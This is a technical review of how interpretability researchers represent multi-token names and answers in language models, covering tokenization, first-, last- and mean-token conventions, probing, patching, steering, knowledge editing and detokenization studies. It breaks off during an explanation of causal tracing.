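# How interpretability methods represent names and answers that span several tokens

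## Why one name has several internal vectors

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a single character from the model's fixed vocabulary. Each input token has its own vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to it. A word that fits into one token has one vector at every layer, while a name like "Eiffel Tower" usually takes up several tokens and so has several vectors. The architecture doesn't mark any one of them as the vector for the name.

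Interpretability researchers study what these vectors contain and how the network uses them, and they often need a single vector to represent a name. To test whether a model encodes the fact that the tower stands in Paris, for example, they have to choose which vector to examine. They usually take the vector at the first token, the vector at the last token, or the average of the vectors at all the name's tokens.

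### How a name becomes a span of tokens

Most current models split text by byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to language. Translation systems then typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any others. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a training corpus, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up whole and rare words stay in pieces. The splits are based on frequency and often don't match units of meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which is split into "un", "h" and "appiness".

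Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, show "Eiffel tower" split into three consecutive tokens, "Eif", "fel" and "tower", which together are the name's span. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, use a different tokenizer, which splits the same name into four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Capitalization can affect the split as much as the tokenizer does. Llama-2-7b splits "Hawaii" into two tokens ("Hawai", "i") and "hawaii" into four ("ha", "w", "ai", "i"). When Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, put entire inputs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into capitals, the token count rose by 7.7%.

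The space before a word can change how a tokenizer splits it. Most tokenizers have one entry for a word with its preceding space and a separate entry, if any, for the bare word. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) gives the example of "together", which may be a single token after a space but "to" and "gether" without one. In cl100k, a tokenizer that OpenAI released in 2022, Land and Meister counted 5,178 words that are one token in one of these forms and two or more in the other. So the same name may have a different number of tokens, and a different last token, at the start of a prompt than in the middle of a sentence.

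Names usually span several tokens. Morand and colleagues found that 87% of the entity mentions in the test set of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of texts with labelled names, have two or more tokens under the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models. The median is three, and some mentions have eight to twelve. These figures vary by tokenizer, because a larger vocabulary generally keeps more names as single tokens. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, compared with 32,000 for Llama-2 and 128,000 for Llama-3.

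### What each position can contain

The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state. Write $h_i^\ell$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Every layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, and each adds its output to what is already there:

$$h_i^\ell = e_i + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention}_i^k + \text{MLP}_i^k\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding, the fixed vector the model looks up for the token at position $i$. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the result as parallel processing streams, one per token position. Each is usually called a residual stream. Attention carries information from one position to another, while the MLP works on each position separately. Phi-2, a small open model, has 32 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so a three-token name gives researchers 96 hidden states to choose from,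 not counting the embeddings.

Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. For the prompt "The Eiffel tower is in", with the name split into three tokens, the mask has these consequences.

| Position | Tokens available there | Tokens that cannot affect its hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| "Eif" | The, Eif | fel, tower, is, in |
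| "fel" | The, Eif, fel | tower, is, in |
| "tower" | The, Eif, fel, tower | is, in |

Two prompts that are identical up to and including position $i$ give exactly the same hidden states at position $i$, whatever follows. If a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and a sentence about Gustave Eiffel's bridges open with the same words, their states at "Eif" are therefore identical and cannot depend on "tower" at any layer. Feucht and colleagues use the Space Needle in Seattle as an example. At "Space", the model has no basis for facts about Seattle, because the next word might as well be "Jam" or "Station". But they add that the beginning of a name sometimes gives the rest away, and a model that has received "The", "E" and "iff" may already have identified the name as the Eiffel Tower. An early position can hold only such a guess, based on frequency and context, and the guess would be the same however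 the text continued.

The main argument for taking a name's vector from its last token is that this is the first position where the whole name is available. The model can put the name together there, but it may not, and sometimes another token matters more. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tested which hidden states restore a correct answer after damage to the subject's tokens. The effect was typically strongest at the last token, but for "Madame de Montesson" the decisive word was "Madame".

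The mask also doesn't single out the last token of the name among later positions, since every position after the name can draw on the full name too. *NER Retriever* (2025), which presents a system that searches text for entities of a requested type, compares the entity's final token with the end-of-sequence token, which comes after the entire sentence and can draw on all of it. Retrieval with the entity's final token scored 0.19 in R-precision (the share of correct results among the top R, where R is the number of correct items that exist), against 0.03 with the end-of-sequence token, so access to the whole name was clearly not enough for good retrieval.

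The mask also prevents the vector at a name's last token from reflecting any explanation that follows the name. In "Paris, a town in Texas", the hidden states at "Paris" cannot reflect "Texas". *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) works around this by feeding the model the sentence twice and taking the vector from the name's second occurrence, which follows a full copy of the sentence.

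### Three conventions

Let a name run from position $a$ to position $b$, so that it has $n = b - a + 1$ tokens. The three common ways to get one vector from it are:

$$\text{first token: } h_a^\ell \qquad \text{last token: } h_b^\ell \qquad \text{mean: } \bar h^\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=a}^{b} h_i^\ell$$

For a one-token name, the first-token vector, the last-token vector and the mean are the same. For longer names they differ, because the causal mask lets each position use only itself and earlier tokens. The first-token vector therefore never includes information from the rest of the name, while the last-token vector can include information from all of it. Mean pooling weights every position equally, so for a three-token name, two thirds of the weight falls on states that the model computed before the name was complete.

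Each formula applies at a chosen layer $\ell$, and the choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of token, so a result for "the last token" is incomplete without the layer. At layer 0, before any attention, the last-token vector of "Eiffel tower" is the embedding of "tower", which is also the last-token vector of "water tower" (apart from a position signal in some models). Information about "Eif" and "fel" can reach that position only through attention in later layers.

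For answers, the first-token convention usually means scoring only the answer's first token. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a full answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Many experiments use only the first of these probabilities, so they cannot distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. Morand and colleagues point out that earlier work on how models recall relations between entities compared only first tokens. They instead use exact match, which requires the whole generated name to equal the target.

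### Where the methods require a choice

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states. The simplest probe is a direction $w$, which gives a hidden state $h$ the score $w^\top h$. The researcher chooses the token position when collecting hidden states for training. For example, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) take $h$ at the last token of each text.

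The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It requires no training. It multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the model's own output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model learns to turn the state at position $i$ into a prediction of token $i+1$, so the lens at "tower" tends to show candidates for the word after the name. The lens also ranks only single tokens. A word with several tokens has no vocabulary entry of its own, so Kaplan and colleagues had to use another method for such words.

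Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects a model's answer by copying it from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with three runs. The first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the internal vectors. The second processes "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second with one vector replaced by its stored counterpart, and if the model now answers "Paris", that vector matters for the answer. The researcher must choose which token positions to replace, and the tokens of the two names must line up, so Zhang and Nanda swap names only for others with the same number of tokens. Another variant needs no second name because it adds random noise to the embeddings of the first.

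Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, to change its output. Researchers must choose which token positions to collect states from when computing the vector, and which positions to add it to. Sadeghi and Becker collect states at the last token of labelled texts and add the vector from the last token of the prompt onward.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced ROME, the best-known method. ROME treats an MLP weight matrix as a store of key-value pairs and inserts a new pair, whose key represents the subject (the Eiffel Tower) and whose value produces the new object (say, Rome). The edited weights apply at every token position, but the key has to come from particular tokens of the subject.

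### Readable, used, editable

People who disagree about the right token often mix up three questions: where a researcher can read a piece of information, where the model uses it, and where an intervention changes the output most. The answers can be different tokens, even for the same fact in the same model.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the information that probes can read from its hidden states. They gave the model descriptions of eight characters in a row and trained probes on the hidden states at the end of each sentence, at layer 45 of 64. The probes could read a character's trait almost perfectly from that character's own description, and with high accuracy from the next character's description. They then patched tokens in short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." When the question was whether the list contained anyone tall, patching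 Alice's tokens changed the answer, but patching Bob's had almost no effect, even though probes had found a character's trait in the description that followed. When the question was who came after Alice, patching the next character's tokens did shift the answer. Whether a model uses the information stored at a position depends on the task, so a patching result for one question may not hold for others.

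*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap within single hidden states. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many features, to compare the features that a probe relied on with those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

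*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the reverse for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its hidden states. On some tasks, steering worked although the logit lens could not read the answer. A trained probe may read answers that the lens misses, because the lens uses only the model's own output matrix.

Even at one token and one layer, reading and steering can favor different directions. Sadeghi and Becker compared a series of them in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

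$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as true and false answers, $\Sigma_W$ describes how much the states vary within a class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for that variation, which helps a classifier, while a large $\lambda$ gives a direction close to $\Delta\mu$. When the side effect on unrelated text was held equal, the best direction for steering was closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A probe's success at the last token is therefore weak evidence that its direction is the right one to add there.

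The layers that carry a fact are also not reliably the best ones to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they used patching to measure which layers carried the information, then edited the fact at different layers. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between patching effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for patching to predict, but the correlation was also near zero for other editing methods. Hase and colleagues kept only the largest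 patching effect at any token in each layer, so their result does not show which token of a name an edit should use.

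## How word pieces are combined at the last token

A model could combine the pieces of a name at its last token, the first position with access to all of them. This process, called detokenization, turns several tokens into one internal representation of a word or name. Researchers have mostly studied it with ordinary words that a tokenizer splits. The evidence is fairly consistent that it begins in the early layers and that the result appears at the last token. Researchers disagree about what the MLPs contribute, and their measures put the completed word at quite different layers.

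### Neurons that respond to whole words

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term "detokenization" to 2022 work on single neurons. A neuron is one unit of an MLP and has one activation value at each token position. Some neurons in that work responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Another early-layer neuron fired on "ing" when that token completed the word "Trending".

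*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) systematically searched Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for neurons that fire on a two-word compound but not on either word when it appears without the other. It used probes to test 21 compounds that mean something different from their separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated word pairs. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words that begin with "Schönhe".

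A few neurons together can represent a word, even though a single neuron does not. The summed activations of three neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. This works because only one word pair can end at a given position, so two pairs that share a neuron never occur there together. A layer can therefore represent far more pairs than it has neurons. These are probing results, and they don't establish that the model uses the sum.

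In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that eight different language models all work in four stages, with detokenization as the first. They based this partly on experiments in which they deleted and swapped adjacent layers in language models, which still kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy.

### Reading whole words from the last token

Kaplan and colleagues tested thousands of words, mainly in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. In one experiment, they checked whether the hidden state at a word's last token reflects that the tokens form a real word. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A simple classifier labelled each item as a word or nonword according to the four most similar hidden states in its training data. Its accuracy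 was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. With hidden states from the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the classifier detects complete words rather than just tokens that often occur together. Comparing the last token with the second-to-last doesn't fully separate these explanations, because the second-to-last token has no access to the last piece and so its hidden state also contains less information about which tokens usually go together. The classifier's errors suggest that familiarity plays some part, since it rejected the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepted "nonwith".

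A more direct test uses words that have their own vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues split such words artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave the model the pieces after 100 tokens of normal context. They then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. They didn't use the output matrix, as the usual logit lens does, because it would show predictions of the next token. At layer 15 the closest vocabulary entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched at one or more layers. Typos also make a tokenizer split a familiar word, as when "develpoment" becomes "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". For typos, the closest entry was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layers, and 66% matched at one or more layers.

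Real multi-token words have no entry of their own in the model's vocabulary, so Kaplan and colleagues studied them with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and uses the model's output to show what the state contains. The prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the hidden state from the word's last token in place of X. With states from the best layers, 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. It repeated 77.4% of the words correctly from at least one layer.

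This is good evidence for the last-token convention, since one vector could often stand in for a word of several tokens. It is weaker evidence that the model had merged the tokens into a unit, because a vector that held each piece separately might also let the model spell the word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words that failed may be missing from the model's internal lexicon, but the information could also have been present in a form that this prompt didn't bring out.

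### What attention and the MLPs contribute

Kaplan and colleagues also examined how information from a word's earlier tokens reaches its last token. In 5,571 two-token words, they measured how strongly the second token attended to the first, and compared this with how strongly one-token words attended to the token before them. Attention within the split words was stronger in layers 1 and 2 but weaker from layer 3 to layer 17. This suggests that the model collects the earlier pieces quickly and then makes little further use of their positions.

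The MLPs then seem to produce the representation of the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues applied their version of the logit lens to the MLP outputs for misspelled words, the correct word appeared at some layer in 70% of cases, a few layers earlier than in the hidden states. To test whether these outputs matter, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and set to zero the MLP outputs at the suffix that the lens decoded as the whole word. This affected about 5% of the layers and cut the rate at which the hidden state matched the word from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect.

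The experiment is partly circular because it removed the vectors that point toward a word and then checked whether the hidden state still pointed toward that word. A test on country names avoids this by measuring the model's answers. Given "The capital of", a country and "is", the model named the right capital in 95% of cases when the country was a single token, and in 88% when Kaplan and colleagues had split it in two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%. Removing the outputs that the lens decoded as the country's name lowered it to 41%, so the model depends on them when it recalls a fact.

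### Tracing "poor" and "error"

Kaplan and colleagues showed that attention and the MLPs both take part, but they did not separate the roles within a single layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, did this with pairs of split words. They started from 8,933 English words that are single tokens for Llama-2-7B, and fed them to the model in pieces. The single token then serves as a reference for what the model should arrive at. They call the match canonicity:

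$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h_{\text{split}},\, h_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ is the hidden state at the last piece of the split word, and $h_{\text{whole}}$ is the hidden state at the single token for the same word. Both come from the second-to-last layer. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their Layer 1 is the network's second layer.

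When a split has higher canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token is more often the same as after the whole word. The two predictions matched in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% among the lowest fifth. For example, "ad|vanced" and "advance|d" both spell "advanced", but only the first leads to sensible continuations such as "technology". After the second, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

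The main experiment compares words that share a token. The split "po|or" has a canonicity of 0.91, so the model reconstructs "poor" well, while "err|or" has a canonicity of only 0.48. Both splits end in "or", so both runs begin with the same embedding at that position, and any difference between them there must have come from the first token through attention.

Busigin and Pinter therefore ran "po|or" and stored the output of Layer 1's attention at "or". They then ran "err|or", replaced the corresponding attention output with the stored one, and let the model finish. The late hidden state at "or" now resembled "poor" more than "error", although the input still spelled "error". To measure the effect across many pairs, they calculated how much of the gap the patch closed:

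$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $c$ is a similarity to the single-token form of the successfully reconstructed word, here "poor". The three values come from the patched run, the unpatched "err|or" run and the "po|or" run. Over 6,409 such pairs, the patch raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split. This closes 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer did. The patch also raised the share of runs with the same top next-token prediction as the successful word from 3.5% to 27.6%.

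Attention also carries information between neighboring words, so Busigin and Pinter tested whether this alone could explain the effect. They applied the same patch to sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which also share their last token. It closed only 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words under the same measure.

To study the MLP, they used pairs with the same first token, such as "folder" (canonicity 0.94) and "food" (0.51), which both begin with "fo". Attention at the last position brings in nearly the same vector in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. The difference between the runs comes from the MLP output.

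| Pairs | Example | Gap closed by Layer 1 attention | Largest gap closed by an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same last token | poor, error | 53% | 28% (Layer 2) |
| Same first token | folder, food | 1% | 53% (Layer 1) |

Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first brings a signal from the earlier token to the last position, and the MLP then combines it with the token already there. The first stage has strong support. Three attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, together account for 39 of the 53 percentage points. The vectors they write depend on the first token but are only weakly aligned with the embedding of the whole word (a mean cosine of 0.053), so attention alone has not produced the word.

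The evidence for the second stage is slightly harder to interpret. "Folder" and "food" differ in their last token, so the patched MLP output may transfer that token's identity along with any information combined from the word's two tokens. But when Busigin and Pinter removed the Layer 1 MLP output at the last position, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing an MLP output after Layer 3 had almost no effect, which suggests that the MLPs contribute in the early layers.

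Early hidden states also predict whether the process will succeed. Busigin and Pinter used the difference between the average hidden states of successful and failed splits at Layer 2 as a probe. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random successful split above a random failed one, was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences (chance is 0.5). These scores cover only the top and bottom fifths of cases ranked by canonicity, and the probe would probably do worse on the 60% in between.

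### Longer words and other models

Words of three or more tokens take more layers to combine, but not in proportion to their length. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six tokens and paired those that differ only at the start, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They patched the whole hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time. For two-token words, the patch closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2. A third token added about three layers, and each further token added less than one, so the patch closed 80% of the gap for six-token words by Layer 6.

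The differing token's distance from the last token matters as well as the word's length. When two three-token words differ in the middle token, the patch reaches 80% at Layer 3, but when they differ in the first token, it doesn't reach 80% until Layer 5.

The middle tokens help pass information about the first token to the last. In words like "anticipation" and "participation", the middle tokens are identical, but their hidden states can differ because the first tokens differ. When Busigin and Pinter copied these hidden states from a failed run into a successful one, canonicity at the last token fell, so the last token must have drawn some of its information about the first token from the middle ones. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each position.

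Corrupting all the middle positions together caused drops of up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words, more than the sum of the drops from corrupting each position separately. When only one position is corrupted, the others can partly make up for it, and information can still travel directly from the first token.

Busigin and Pinter found the two stages in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers depended on how each model represents token positions. Some models add a learned vector for each absolute position, while others use rotary encoding or ALiBi, which build the distance between two tokens into attention. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last token's hidden state closes at least 80% of the gap.

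| Position encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama-2, Gemma-2, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | two GPT-2 models, GPT-Neo, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Size, number of layers, tokenizer and training data don't explain the split between rotary and learned encodings. GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer and training corpus, but for two-token words GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches the threshold at Layer 1, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned encoding, at Layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative encodings let an attention head pick out the preceding token in one step, while models with learned encodings first have to identify that token. They have not tested this explanation, and BLOOM's results for longer words show that access to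 relative positions doesn't guarantee that a model combines word pieces quickly.

### Evidence from GPT-2's first-layer weights

All these experiments run a model on chosen words. Kamoda and colleagues instead analyzed the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers, without running it. In the first layer, the inputs to attention are simply token embeddings plus position embeddings. The score that decides how much the token at position $i$ attends to the token at position $j$ therefore breaks down into six terms. The one that concerns only the two tokens is

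$$T^{ee}_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W\, e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the token embeddings, $W$ is a matrix that comes from the weights of one attention head, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are scaling factors. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as possible earlier tokens.

For the current token "iens", head 7 gives its highest score to "sap", forming "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", forming "Aliens". It also links the parts of names, with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" scoring highest for "Jackson". Averaged over current tokens, its scores distinguish frequent token pairs from others with an AUROC of 0.88, the highest of the layer's 12 heads. Other heads have quite different patterns. Head 1, for example, gives its highest scores to a copy of the current token, which is of little use for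 assembling words.

Two of the other terms depend only on position, and together they favor nearby tokens. GPT-2's first layer therefore has a built-in tendency to attend to nearby tokens that often form a word or name with the current one. Detokenization needs this as a first step, but a head can attend to the right token long before the last position contains the combined word. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the hidden state after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap.

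Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a model shouldn't merge every pair of neighboring tokens, since most one-token words need no assembly. They don't explain how GPT-2 avoids this. Their full decomposition relies on GPT-2's learned position vectors and on bias terms that newer models such as Llama-3 lack.

### Fragments and new vocabulary entries

A model that assembles "Layla" from "L", "ay" and "la" may first form "Lay". Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found such intermediate pieces in Qwen3-30B-A3B and call the process subword detokenization. They used the same kind of repetition prompt as Kaplan and colleagues, but tested the hidden states at every token of a word. At "ay", the model could already write out "Lay" from the state after the first layer. At "la", it could write out "Layla" from the fifth layer. They saw the same progression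 in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

This is consistent with the relays that Busigin and Pinter found, and it adds that, in at least some words, a middle token holds a combination of the pieces so far. A hidden state in the middle of a name can therefore represent a fragment that is itself a different word.

Mehta and colleagues wanted the fragments for a practical purpose. Tokenizers split many languages far more finely than English. In Qwen3, Odia, an Indian language, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. Adding entries to the vocabulary reduces the number of tokens, but each new entry needs an embedding. Kaplan and colleagues had proposed deriving it from the hidden state at the word's last token. They find the earliest layer from which the model can repeat the word and convert the hidden state there into an embedding with a linear map,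 which they then refine in a short training run.

Kaplan and colleagues added new words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary using the model's representation at each word's last token. The usual alternative is to average the embeddings of the word's pieces, before any layer has processed them. On English Wikipedia text, the last-token version predicted the new words correctly in 17.1% of cases, compared with 7.1% for averaging. On Arabic Wikipedia, the figures were 40.2% and 11.7%. Accuracy over all English tokens was 52.2% in the original model, 51.9% in the last-token version and 47.3% with averaging.

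Mehta and colleagues found more mixed results across fourteen languages. Last-token embeddings did better than the alternatives for most languages in non-Latin scripts, in several cases by around 20 points, but averaging did best for languages in Latin script. Last-token embeddings also did badly for languages that the model doesn't officially support, possibly because its hidden states for those words are less informative. The results suggest that the quality of a last-token vector is limited by how well the model can assemble the word. They are only weak evidence about mean pooling as interpretability researchers use it, because neither method averages hidden states from later layers.

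Mehta and colleagues got two to three times as many new entries when they added fragments as well as whole words. A fragment can come from many different words, and each yields a different vector. For "cat", they preferred the vector from the separate word to the one from "caterpillar", and this preference slightly improved results on a reading test.

### Stored words or continuous composition

Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with an inner lexicon. On this view, the MLPs work as a memory in which the collected pieces act as a key for retrieving a stored representation of the word. The main evidence is that the MLP outputs match the whole word before the hidden state does, and that removing those outputs prevents the word from appearing. The failures also fit, since a lexicon would lack some rare words.

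Busigin and Pinter argue that the Layer 1 MLP computes an individual word by a continuous transformation of its input, rather than by looking the word up. When they multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at normal strength (a factor of 1), then declined. In their view, a lookup would have produced a threshold or a step.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The experiment scaled the MLP's output, and multiplying that vector by a half or by two would change the hidden state gradually even if the MLP had looked up a stored vector. A better test would vary the MLP's input, for example by moving the attention signal step by step from that of "po" to that of "err", and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps from one word to another.

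Kaplan and colleagues' ablation does not prove their explanation either. An MLP that computes "eating" from "eat" and "ing" would also write a vector for "eating", and removing that vector would cause the same damage.

The two positions are also closer than the words "lexicon" and "composition" suggest. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning that it builds a word from several vectors and may store the same word in more than one layer. The three "social security" neurons show how this could work. Each has a graded response and takes part in many other word pairs, yet their sum identifies one compound. The weights therefore contain something specific to that compound, but no separate entry for it. The remaining dispute is over how much depends on having learned the particular word. A pure lexicon should fail on a new word made of familiar parts, while a general method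 of composition should produce something useful.

### Why the layer numbers differ

Five measures for Llama-2-7B give answers that range from layer 1 to layer 15.

| Measure | Layer |
|---|---|
| The last piece attends unusually strongly to earlier pieces | 1–2 |
| A patched hidden state closes 80% of the canonicity gap | 2 for two tokens, 6 for six |
| The model can best repeat a multi-token word from the hidden state | 5–7 |
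| A classifier best separates words from nonwords | 13 |
| The closest vocabulary entry is most often the split word | about 15 |

These figures are consistent because they depend on different properties of the hidden state. A patch at Layer 2 succeeds if the state contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish combining the word's pieces. The comparison with the vocabulary is much stricter, since the state must already point in nearly the same direction as the word's input embedding. The repetition prompt is between the two in strictness, because the model can process the inserted vector through all its layers, but the vector has to be usable as an input. The last-token state at Layer 2 may therefore contain all the information about a word even if a logit lens doesn't reveal the word.

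The layers where a spelled-out word is easiest to read can differ from those where the model needs it. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with each character as a separate token. They counted an original token as recovered if it appeared among the five closest vocabulary entries at any position. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers and most of them in the later ones. They then removed the direction of each original token from the hidden states at its characters. Doing this from the early layers onward greatly reduced the model's accuracy, but starting after the later rise in recoverable tokens made little difference.

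They also tested the role of attention by blocking it between characters of the same token. Blocking it in the first five layers reduced recovery in all three models, which is consistent with the early role of attention in Busigin and Pinter's experiments.

However, the overall recovery score is a poor predictor of how well different models handle spelled-out input. On the easier of two science tests, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 53.8% of the tokens and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Qwen may use word representations that don't resemble its input embeddings, which the score would not count. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery is associated with robustness within a model family, but they could not explain the differences between families.

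In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) compared how closely combined word pieces resemble whole-word representations at each layer. The five model families they studied fell into three groups, each with a different pattern across layers. A layer that works well in Llama-2-7B is therefore only a starting point for finding a suitable layer in another model, even at the same token position.

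### Why names remain a harder case

Canonicity applies only to words that also exist as a single token, because it compares the split form with that token. Of the 338,850 English words Busigin and Pinter started with, only 8,933 met this condition for Llama-2-7B. They also converted every word to lowercase. Their experiments therefore leave out nearly all the names that interpretability researchers work with, including "Eiffel Tower". Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that the mechanism may differ for words that always have several tokens.

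Artificial splits are also unusual because a model normally receives "poor" as one token and has rarely or never seen it as "po|or". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) concludes that models can process such irregular splits in their input, although they are very unlikely to generate them. A real multi-token name, however, has no single-token version, and the model has learned from its usual sequence of tokens. This might make the pieces easier to combine. It might also make a full merger less necessary, since no later layer has learned to use a single-token vector for that name.

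Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test covers natural multi-token words, but it works word by word, so it doesn't show whether "Eiffel" and "Tower" combine in the same way. Direct evidence for names of several words comes from "social security" in Pythia and from the attention scores for "Peter" and "Jackson" in GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter's patching experiment found only a small effect for ordinary neighbors such as "the" and "cat". Names like "Eiffel Tower" lie somewhere between ordinary neighbors and "po|or", but no one has yet measured where.

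## How facts about an entity gather at its last token

After combining the tokens of "Space Needle" into one name, a model still has to connect that name with Seattle, which is a separate task. A model can combine the tokens of "Wilson Brown" into a person's name, for example, but if its training text never mentioned a basketball player called Wilson Brown, it has no team or birthplace to add.

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in". The usual account of how a model gets from there to "Seattle" comes mainly from experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J in 2022 and 2023. It has four steps:

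1. In the first layers, attention brings information about the name's earlier tokens to its last token.
2. MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts about the Space Needle to the hidden state at that token, including facts that the prompt doesn't ask for.
3. Information about the relation, "is in", moves to the last token of the prompt.
4. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token of the prompt read the state at the end of the name and bring back "Seattle".

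The last-token convention comes mainly from this account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the gathering of subject information at the final subject token as part of the "canonical picture".

### Causal tracing

The first evidence came from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced. It adds random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer, and then repeats the noisy run with one hidden state from a normal run put back in its place. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state held enough information for the rest of the model to recover the answer. The indirect effect of the state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ is the probability that it brings back:

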